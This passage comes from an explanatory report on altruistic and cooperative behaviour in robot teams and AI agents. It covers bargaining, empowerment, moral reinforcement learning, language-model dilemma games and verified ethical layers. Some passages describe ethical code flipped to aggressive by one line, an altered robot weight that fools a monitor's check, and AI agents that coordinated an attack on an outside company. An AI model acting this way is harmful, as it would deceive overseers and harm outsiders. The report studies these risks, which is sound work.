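Both robots gain from either agreement, but the cleaning robot prefers one favour for one favour, and it has less to lose if they reach no agreement. If the robots adopt its preferred agreement, together they gain a third less than they could have. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that an agent's negotiating strength affects the code. A single owner of both robots would choose the agreement with the larger total gain, without any bargaining.

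The proposal included no results because the researchers were still building the system. It also assumes that an agent never breaks a rule it has accepted, which removes much of what makes cooperation difficult. The researchers argue that agreements might last because reciprocal altruism is stable when players expect to meet again and can easily monitor one another. These conditions are more likely to hold in a care home than on a city street.

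Agents could also agree on a rule that people would reject. For example, three robots might agree to take turns in the only lift and never leave it free for a visitor. Nallur and Collier suggest designing the language agents use for rules so that it can't express forbidden ones. This only blocks rules the designer thinks to forbid, so someone still has to foresee the worst cases.

### Keeping another robot's options open

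Bargaining is slow, and some robots can't communicate at all, but a robot can still help by keeping plenty of options open for others. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani of the University of Hertfordshire base their version of this approach on *empowerment*, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The university's *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017) describes their proposal as a possible replacement for Asimov's three laws. A robot would try to preserve its own options and those of a human partner, stay close to the person and follow their lead.

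Salge gives the example of a robot that stops whenever it meets resistance, a common safety feature. If the robot is standing in someone's escape route, it should move. The robot doesn't need a specific rule about escape routes, because a blocked exit reduces the number of places the person can reach.

The same idea would apply between robots. Imagine a hallway of five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5. Below square 3 is a doorway, and below the doorway is an alcove with robot B in it. Robot A is standing in the doorway. If we count the squares that B can occupy within three moves, including the alcove, A's position makes a large difference:

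| Where A stops | A's moves | Squares open to B |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0 | 1 |
| Square 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Square 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Square 1 | 3 | 5 |

A needs only a model of how B can move and a way to compare B's options with its own delay, so it doesn't have to know where B is going. If each extra square open to B is worth 0.8 of a move to A, A should go to square 2. Compared with staying in the doorway, that opens three more squares to B, worth 2.4 moves, and takes A two moves. Going on to square 1 would take another move and open only one more square, worth 0.8.

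More options don't always help, though. Suppose B is nearly out of power. A can either leave the charger, which opens one square to B, or open the door of an empty storeroom, which opens six. If A only counts squares, it will open the storeroom. Looking further ahead would correct this, because B will have no options once its battery is flat, but A would then need to know B's charge and predict much more than B's next few moves.

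Looking ahead doesn't solve every case. If B needs square 2, A helps only by stopping on 4, even though stopping on either square leaves the same number of squares open. If B is selfish, it could use its extra options to take A's place and keep it. Salge also wants a robot to block a person who is about to step into danger, which reduces the person's options now to protect those they will have later. If the robot misjudged the danger, it would obstruct the person without protecting them.

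The university's article says that empowerment often produces surprisingly natural behaviour, but it gives no measurements of how much a robot helps its partner. The method requires only that the partner's movements be predictable enough for the helper to model. The partner needs no memory, published rule or wish to cooperate.

### Learning agents with different morals

A designer can give robots that learn their behaviour different ethical rules by rewarding different things. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) do this with pairs of software agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Some rewards depend on the consequences of an action and others on whether the agent follows a norm. The researchers also distinguish between societal norms and an agent's own virtues, and between agents with one virtue and agents with several. The pairs play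 repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma, in which someone has to accept a loss to spare everybody a bigger one.

A hypothetical pair of robots at the charger shows why it matters which robots meet. Robot A's reward is the two robots' total gain. Helping always adds 0.75 to that total, so A should learn to help any partner. Robot B's reward is its own gain, minus 1 point whenever it refuses a partner that helped it the day before. Refusing such a partner would save B 0.25 points but lose it 1, so B should learn to repay help.

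With a selfish partner, A loses 0.25 every day and B loses nothing. When A and B meet, A helps first, B repays it, and each gains 0.75 a day. But two robots like B could keep refusing to help each other. If neither helped yesterday, neither faces a penalty for refusing today, and a robot that considers only today's reward has no reason to begin. In that case the mixed pair does better than two robots like B, even though A and B share only the knowledge of what the other did last.

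A's weakness is general. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Tennant and colleagues, and a later study by the same group, as evidence that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make agents easier to exploit.

### Language models in moral dilemmas

Language models may bring moral tendencies that no one chose for the task. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in two repeated two-player games, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally, so each is tempted to let the other contribute.

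Each game had a neutral version and three moral ones, in which a model had to decide whether to report earnings honestly to a business partner, respect users' privacy or manufacture a product cleanly. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies split the market evenly if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company takes 75 per cent of the users. If both violate it, the scandal shrinks the market to 60 users, 30 for each.

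The prompts gave the models no explicit goal. Each model had a memory of the last three rounds and received its opponent's move after every round. In the main tests, the opponent either always cooperated or always defected. In half the set-ups, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions | Match with opponent's last move, moral versions |
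|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

Every model cooperated more when the choice had a moral side, but none did so consistently. The last column helps distinguish generosity from reciprocity. A model that always made the same move would match its opponent half the time, because half the opponents cooperated. GPT-4o-mini was the most cooperative model and matched its opponent barely more than half the time, so it was closest to André and Nolfi's Helper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved more like a Reciprocator, and Qwen3 was close to Selfish.

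Opponents affected the models to very different degrees. Backmann and colleagues analysed statistically which conditions best predicted each model's cooperation. The opponent accounted for about 37 per cent of the predictive weight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than any other condition, but only 15 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 responded to a defecting opponent in the public goods game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it defected whatever the opponent did. The models also played one another in a smaller set of tests that used only the clean-manufacturing story. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed relatively cooperative in both games, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

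The more cooperative models also scored lower on payoff, but the test's design almost guaranteed this. The payoff score compares each move with the best and worst moves available in that round, and defecting is always the best one. The opponents never changed their behaviour, so no model could gain future cooperation by cooperating now. The tests therefore show how willing a model is to lose out for a moral reason, but give little evidence about whether its generosity would benefit it among partners that respond.

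All nine models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game. Headleand's most successful Vessels did much the same when they stopped helping at low charge. A robot's owner might want this behaviour even though it looks bad in a test of morals, as long as the robot doesn't decide too readily that its survival is at stake.

The story around the game also affected cooperation, which in most models was highest with a business partner and lower with a competitor, even though cheating the competitor also harmed users or the environment. Rewording the instructions changed cooperation by an average of only 1.8 percentage points in the two models tested. So two robots running the same language model might treat each other quite differently if their owners' instructions describe one as a colleague and the other as a rival.

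Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a robot would do today. But an owner still has reason to find out how a particular model treats partners that help, refuse or change their minds, because the models varied.

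## Predicting, verifying and testing altruistic behaviour

Watching a robot shows how it treats others only in the situations that come up. Winfield and colleagues had robots simulate the results of their actions before moving, so that they could handle situations they hadn't been programmed for. Computer scientists then tried to prove that such a robot always makes the intended choice. Both approaches worked well when a robot had one other robot to protect, but had difficulty when it had two.

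### A robot that simulates before it acts

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a *consequence engine*, a simulator that runs alongside a robot's normal controller. The engine models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. For each action the robot could take next, it predicts what would happen to everyone, scores the danger and passes the scores to the controller.

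Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Being safe scores 0, a low-speed collision scores 4 and falling in scores 10.

| Robot's next action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

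Compared with standing still, this adds 4 to the robot's danger and takes 6 off the person's. Under Hamilton's rule, the robot should do it if 6*r* > 4, which means giving the person's safety more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own. The researchers' rule has no such limit. If the robot's choice affects the person's danger at all, the robot ignores its own, so it would fall into the hole even to reduce the person's danger from 1 to 0. That may be right when a person is at risk, but it would be wasteful between robots.

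The experiments used one robot to protect another. A small wheeled robot stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, which existed only in software. The helper was the same model of robot with a consequence engine. Twice a second, the engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible destinations. It ran on a laptop, and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The researchers replaced the simple rule with a weighted sum that drew the helper towards its destination and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger.

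On its own, the helper avoided the hole in every run. When one other robot was in danger, the helper rescued it every time by driving into its path, which triggered that robot's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole. The rescue therefore required the other robot to react as the helper's model predicted, but not to share the helper's concern for others. A robot without obstacle avoidance might have hit the helper and carried on.

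Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports a third set of 33 runs, in which two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. The helper saved one robot 16 times, both robots three times and neither 14 times. Small differences in when and where the robots started often determined which one the helper detected first. In the failed runs, it set off towards one robot, detected the other and switched course, leaving too little time to save either.

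The researchers had deliberately given the helper no rule for choosing which robot to save, partly because they thought ethicists should write that rule. But the helper had time to save one robot, so even an arbitrary rule, such as finishing the first rescue it starts, would probably have prevented most of the failures. As at the doorway, a robot that can't break ties can have trouble choosing between two equally good options.

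Neither of the robots in danger had a consequence engine. If several robots in a team had consequence engines, each would have to predict what the others would do while they were predicting what it would do.

### A separate ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, developed the idea into an *ethical layer* that checks what a robot's ordinary controller is about to do and can overrule it. They argue that a separate layer would be easier to standardise across different robots, and that people could check it without examining the whole machine.

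They tested the layer on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall, with a second Nao playing the part of a person. About once a second, the layer lists places the robot could go, including points on the person's expected path. It predicts where both of them would end up in each case, then gives each of them a score that depends on the final distance *d*, in metres, from a dangerous spot:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

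The score is 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If nobody has given the robot an order and the person isn't in danger, the layer adds the two scores. Otherwise, it counts only the person's score. The layer overrules the controller if the best option scores more than 0.2 above the worst.

This puts Asimov's laws in their original order, so the robot protects people first, obeys orders second and protects itself last. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws as a convenient example and don't expect them to suit many practical jobs. Four experiments tested the order of priority.

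| What the person does | Order to the robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | None | Turned away from the dangerous place it had been heading for |
| Stands still | Go to the dangerous place | Went there |
| Walks towards danger | None | Blocked the person's path, then went to its own destination |
| Walks towards danger | Go to the other place | Blocked the person's path, then obeyed |

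In the third experiment, the robot got closer to the danger than the person did, so the rescue was altruistic by this report's definition. In the second experiment, however, the person was standing still and would be safe wherever the robot went, so every option had the same score and nothing triggered the layer to step in. It would have let through any order that didn't affect the person's safety. It has no score for other robots, so it could also let through an order to push one of them into danger.

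(The printed settings can't all be right. The layer treats a person as moving only above 0.05 metres per second, but the robot playing the person walked at no more than about 0.03.)

The published paths for the first experiment cover five trials. A robot with a one-in-three chance of failing each trial would still succeed in all five about 13 per cent of the time, so the experiments show that the layer can work but not how reliable it is.

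Vanderelst and Winfield then sent two people towards two different dangers. They thought a reasonable robot would start with whoever was closer to danger. To their surprise, the robot went to the slower person, who was further from danger.

This follows from the scores. Suppose the robot could stop the faster person 0.3 metres from danger, which scores 0.62, or the slower one 0.6 metres from it, which scores 0.97. The layer evaluates only one action at a time, so it scores the other person as walking into danger, at 0.08. The totals are 0.70 for stopping the faster person and 1.05 for stopping the slower one. Stopping the faster person first might have left time to save both, but the layer doesn't evaluate sequences of actions.

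Adding a second robot with the same layer might not help. Unless each robot could predict what the other would do, both would go to the slower person. The robots would then do better with two different rules, or with one shared rule that used numbered tags to assign each robot a person.

### How one line of code changes a helper

A robot like this is easy to make harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had the two Naos play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The robot playing the person had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and could go to either button, point to either button or do nothing. Its ethical layer assumed that the person would go wherever that robot pointed.

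An earlier version of the paper by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) includes the line of code they changed. The layer works out one score for the person and one for the robot, and this line determines which score it tries to maximise.

| Robot | What it maximises | If the person heads for the correct button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
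| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct button and blocks the person | Goes to the correct button |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from the person's loss. In terms of Hamilton's rule, it gives the person's result a negative weight, which biologists call spite.

The change was easy because a robot has to know what a person wants and how they will react, whether it is to help or harm them well. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about manufacturers that build in subtle ways to exploit customers, users who choose bad settings, and above all hackers who take over a whole fleet. In 2016 they thought ethical robots could still be a practical way to prevent some harm, as long as legislation dealt with misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical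 robots at all.

Hackers can also attack robots with no explicit ethics, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical layer makes hacking easier because it concentrates control of the robot's behaviour in a few rules. This is a good reason to protect those rules, but a weaker reason to leave them out. Even a selfish delivery robot has to predict how people and other robots will move, and a hacker could misuse those predictions.

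A rule shared by a team of robots can fail in all of them at once. If ten robots download the same altered line of code, all ten change sides, whereas the same mistake might affect only two if the team's software came from five manufacturers. However, five programs also give a hacker more places to look for a weakness.

A robot with an altered weight could still appear to follow its rule. Butler and Egerstedt's condition requires the sum of a robot's own term and its weighted effect on others to be no more than zero. If an altered robot had a weight of −1 for its neighbour, it could accept an own term of 4 to set the neighbour back by 5, because 4 − 1 × 5 = −1. The condition would hold even though both robots would be worse off. A monitor would catch this only if it used the team's agreed weights instead of the ones stored in the robot.

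Vanderelst and Winfield also consider having robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed this check would shut down. In the 2018 version, it would carry on without its ethical rules. For a team, the better response depends on where the robot is when it fails the check. For example, a robot that shuts down in a doorway will block everybody, whereas one that carries on without its ethical rules will eventually drive through.

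### What a proof covers

Tests can only sample what a robot might do. In *model checking*, a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to the consequence engine.

The method needs a finite number of possible situations, so the researchers replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares and rewrote the engine in a language their checker could handle. The grid had a hole in the centre, with a robot and two people along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

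The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination, but it couldn't prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because in some cases a person did. The researchers therefore checked a narrower property for each person, which held for both: if the robot detects that the person is in danger and has a safe path to them, the person doesn't fall into the hole.

A second program calculated how often people fell into the hole. The first person never did, but the second fell in about 72 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, which often left the hole between it and the second person. The proved property didn't apply in those cases because the robot had no safe path. A reader who saw only the proof might think both people were fairly safe.

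The researchers hadn't expected the property to hold for both people, since the robot might have had to choose between them. It held only because, whenever both were in danger, the hole happened to be in the way of one of them.

They also checked the engine without a grid. The checker gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad results: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The engine chose an action that put a person in the hole only when every other action would have done so too. Similar checks of the other results confirmed that the engine followed the intended priorities.

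The proof is stronger evidence than a few dozen trials, but it covers only how the engine chooses between predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop, the person can still fall in even though the engine chose correctly. The proof also doesn't show that the priorities are good. Dennis and colleagues point out that their language always gives people priority, so it can't allow a robot to get slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction. It also treats a given result as equally bad whatever the context, and evaluates only one action at a time, so a series of approved moves could leave a robot with only bad options.

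Vanderelst and Winfield hoped that verification would catch surprises like the robot that saved the slower person. It could do so only if someone thought to check the right property, such as "if the robot can save both people, it does". The layer did exactly what its formula required, so a proof that it always chose the highest total would have succeeded without revealing the surprise.

A proof would be a better way to catch the aggressive robot. Reversing the sign of the score breaks the intended priorities, so the altered program would fail the check. But someone would have to check the program the robot is running, since the original would still pass.

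### Checking several robots

Each extra robot multiplies the number of situations to check. A robot that can be in any of 25 places with any of 10 battery levels has 250 possible states. Two robots have 62,500 possible combined states, and ten have about 10²⁴, far too many to check one by one.

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) discusses possible ways to deal with this, such as using smaller models with realistic assumptions about how robots interact. But a model can be too simple. If it treats robots as points without width, researchers could prove that one robot can always pull over to let another pass, even in a corridor too narrow for both. How to make sure that a robot's code matches the model is still an open question.

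Robots can also run checks while moving. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) does this with drones using *reachability analysis*, which works out everywhere a vehicle could be within a given time. The researchers tested the method in 140 outdoor flights across six swarm deployments. Many earlier studies relied on simulation or on indoor tracking systems and local Wi-Fi, as Winfield and Vanderelst's experiments did. Outdoors, messages arrive late and the drones' small computers need time to finish each check, so designers have to trade off the size of the swarm against how far ahead and how often it runs checks.

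This method prevents collisions but does not address whether the drones help one another. Work on verifying ethical choices has mostly dealt with one machine at a time. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, combines a separate ethical layer with reasoning that people can verify. An approach by Ghosh and Smith, described in *Formal Raising* (2026), does consider several agents. It uses deontic logic, the logic of what an agent must or may do, and its example is an autonomous drone.

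Butler and Egerstedt's theorem suggests a way to avoid checking the huge number of combinations. Its guarantee depends on each robot meeting its own condition, so engineers could check the robots one at a time. Ten robots would need ten manageable checks, although the theorem's assumptions about weights and available commands would still have to hold.

### Whether people can recognise altruism

Headleand asked people to judge videos of his later simulations, in which human-like characters tried to get out through a narrow exit. Altruistic characters moved aside for others or went back for the injured, while egoistic ones looked after themselves. Utilitarian characters helped only when the group was doing badly and they themselves were doing well.

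In the first experiment, 51 people watched six videos and ranked the three kinds of behaviour by how likely each was to be the one shown. About 65 per cent of their first choices were correct, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Adding simulated emotion made the characters more believable but their behaviour hardly any easier to identify.

The second experiment had 78 people and added characters with no ethical rule, which just steered towards the exit. A random guess would now be right 25 per cent of the time.

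| Behaviour shown | Viewers who identified it | Average believability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 62% | 3.9 |
| Utilitarian | 58% | 3.6 |
| Altruistic | 56% | 3.1 |
| No ethical rule | 62% | 1.9 |

(The thesis prints one column of believability ratings twice, which gives more ratings than viewers. The averages here come from its totals, which do fit 78 viewers.)

People clearly did better than guessing, but they were given definitions and only a few options, which is easier than noticing altruism without being told to look for it. A third of the viewers thought the egoistic characters had no ethical rule, and some of them said selfishness didn't count as ethics. Altruism was the least believable of the three ethical behaviours. In the first experiment, one viewer found it unrealistic because the characters didn't protect themselves.

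A bigger problem is that how a robot's behaviour looks is a poor guide to its effects. In the shell game, the helpful robot and the aggressive one both sometimes point to a button and sometimes do nothing, so someone who doesn't know which button is correct can't tell them apart. Headleand's own altruistic Vessels would probably have looked generous on video too, although most of them ran out of battery.

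Experts could judge a robot's choices instead of its appearance. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues proposed, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This test would expose the aggressive robot if the ethicist knew which button was correct, but it would be less useful for a team. In the traffic example with the permit road, an ethicist might approve of each altruist's decision to make room for others, even though together those decisions made the average journey longer.

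### A proposed test for a team

Testing a team's altruism therefore requires measuring the outcome for the whole group, including when some members don't do their part. The test proposed below is based on the results in this report, and none of the researchers discussed here has run it.

In a hypothetical test, ten robots with two owners share two chargers, a narrow corridor and a lift that visitors also use. The tester changes four things.

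| What changes | Settings | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of robots with the altruistic rule | 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 | Benefits that appear only above a certain share, or harm that appears only in a mixed group |
| One faulty robot | None, stuck in a doorway, always asking for help, or trying to harm others | A team that depends on every member |
| Weights | One agreed list, every robot favouring itself, or every robot favouring the others | Robots that all follow their rule but all fall behind |
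| Manufacturers | One, or several that developed their robots separately | Clashing conventions and misunderstood signals |

Tests must include populations in which only some robots are altruistic. With the permit road, altruism did harm only in a mixed population, so a test of populations with no altruists and only altruists would have found that it made no difference. The harm arose because the altruists had fewer routes to choose from, so the tester should choose the altruists at random in some runs and pick the robots with the fewest options in others.

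The faulty robot should sometimes be one that matters little to the team but can block a robot that matters a lot. When testing robots from mixed manufacturers, the tester should choose robots whose developers have not worked together, since robots that learned or evolved together may rely on signals that other robots cannot interpret.

The tester should also measure three things. The first is the benefit to the group, which should include how much work the robots complete and how many still have charge. The tester should compare these results with those of a wholly selfish group and those of a simple priority order. If the priority order does just as well, the owners don't need anything more complicated.

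The tester should measure an altruistic robot's losses against what it would have gained by refusing to help and against what it would have gained in a wholly selfish group. At the charger, a helper always does worse than if it had refused. It does better than it would in a selfish group if its partner also helps, and worse if its partner is selfish. An owner can use the second comparison to decide whether to join the arrangement at all, so the tester should report it separately for each owner.

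The last measure is harm to outsiders, such as how long visitors wait for the lift and how often robots bump into them. Agents that work well together can still harm others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which AI agents coordinated an attack on an outside company.

The table has 11 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 264 combinations. Testing each one on real robots in 100 half-hour runs would take about 18 months without a break. It would make more sense to simulate them all, then repeat the worst ones with real robots. The real runs are still needed because small physical differences can change the result, as they did for the robot that dithered between two rescues. Detecting rare accidents would take more than 100 runs, because even if no robot hit a visitor in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

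A single pass mark would leave out most of what the owners need to know. If one robot in ten fails and the team's output falls by about a tenth, the team has lost only that robot's work, but if output falls by half, the other robots were depending on it. The first team might be fine in a public building, while the second would need close supervision or a way to remove a faulty robot quickly.

The results would apply only to the software version tested. Changing one line of code turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one, so the owners would have to repeat at least part of the test after every update. A certificate like the one Loke proposes would also need renewing each time.
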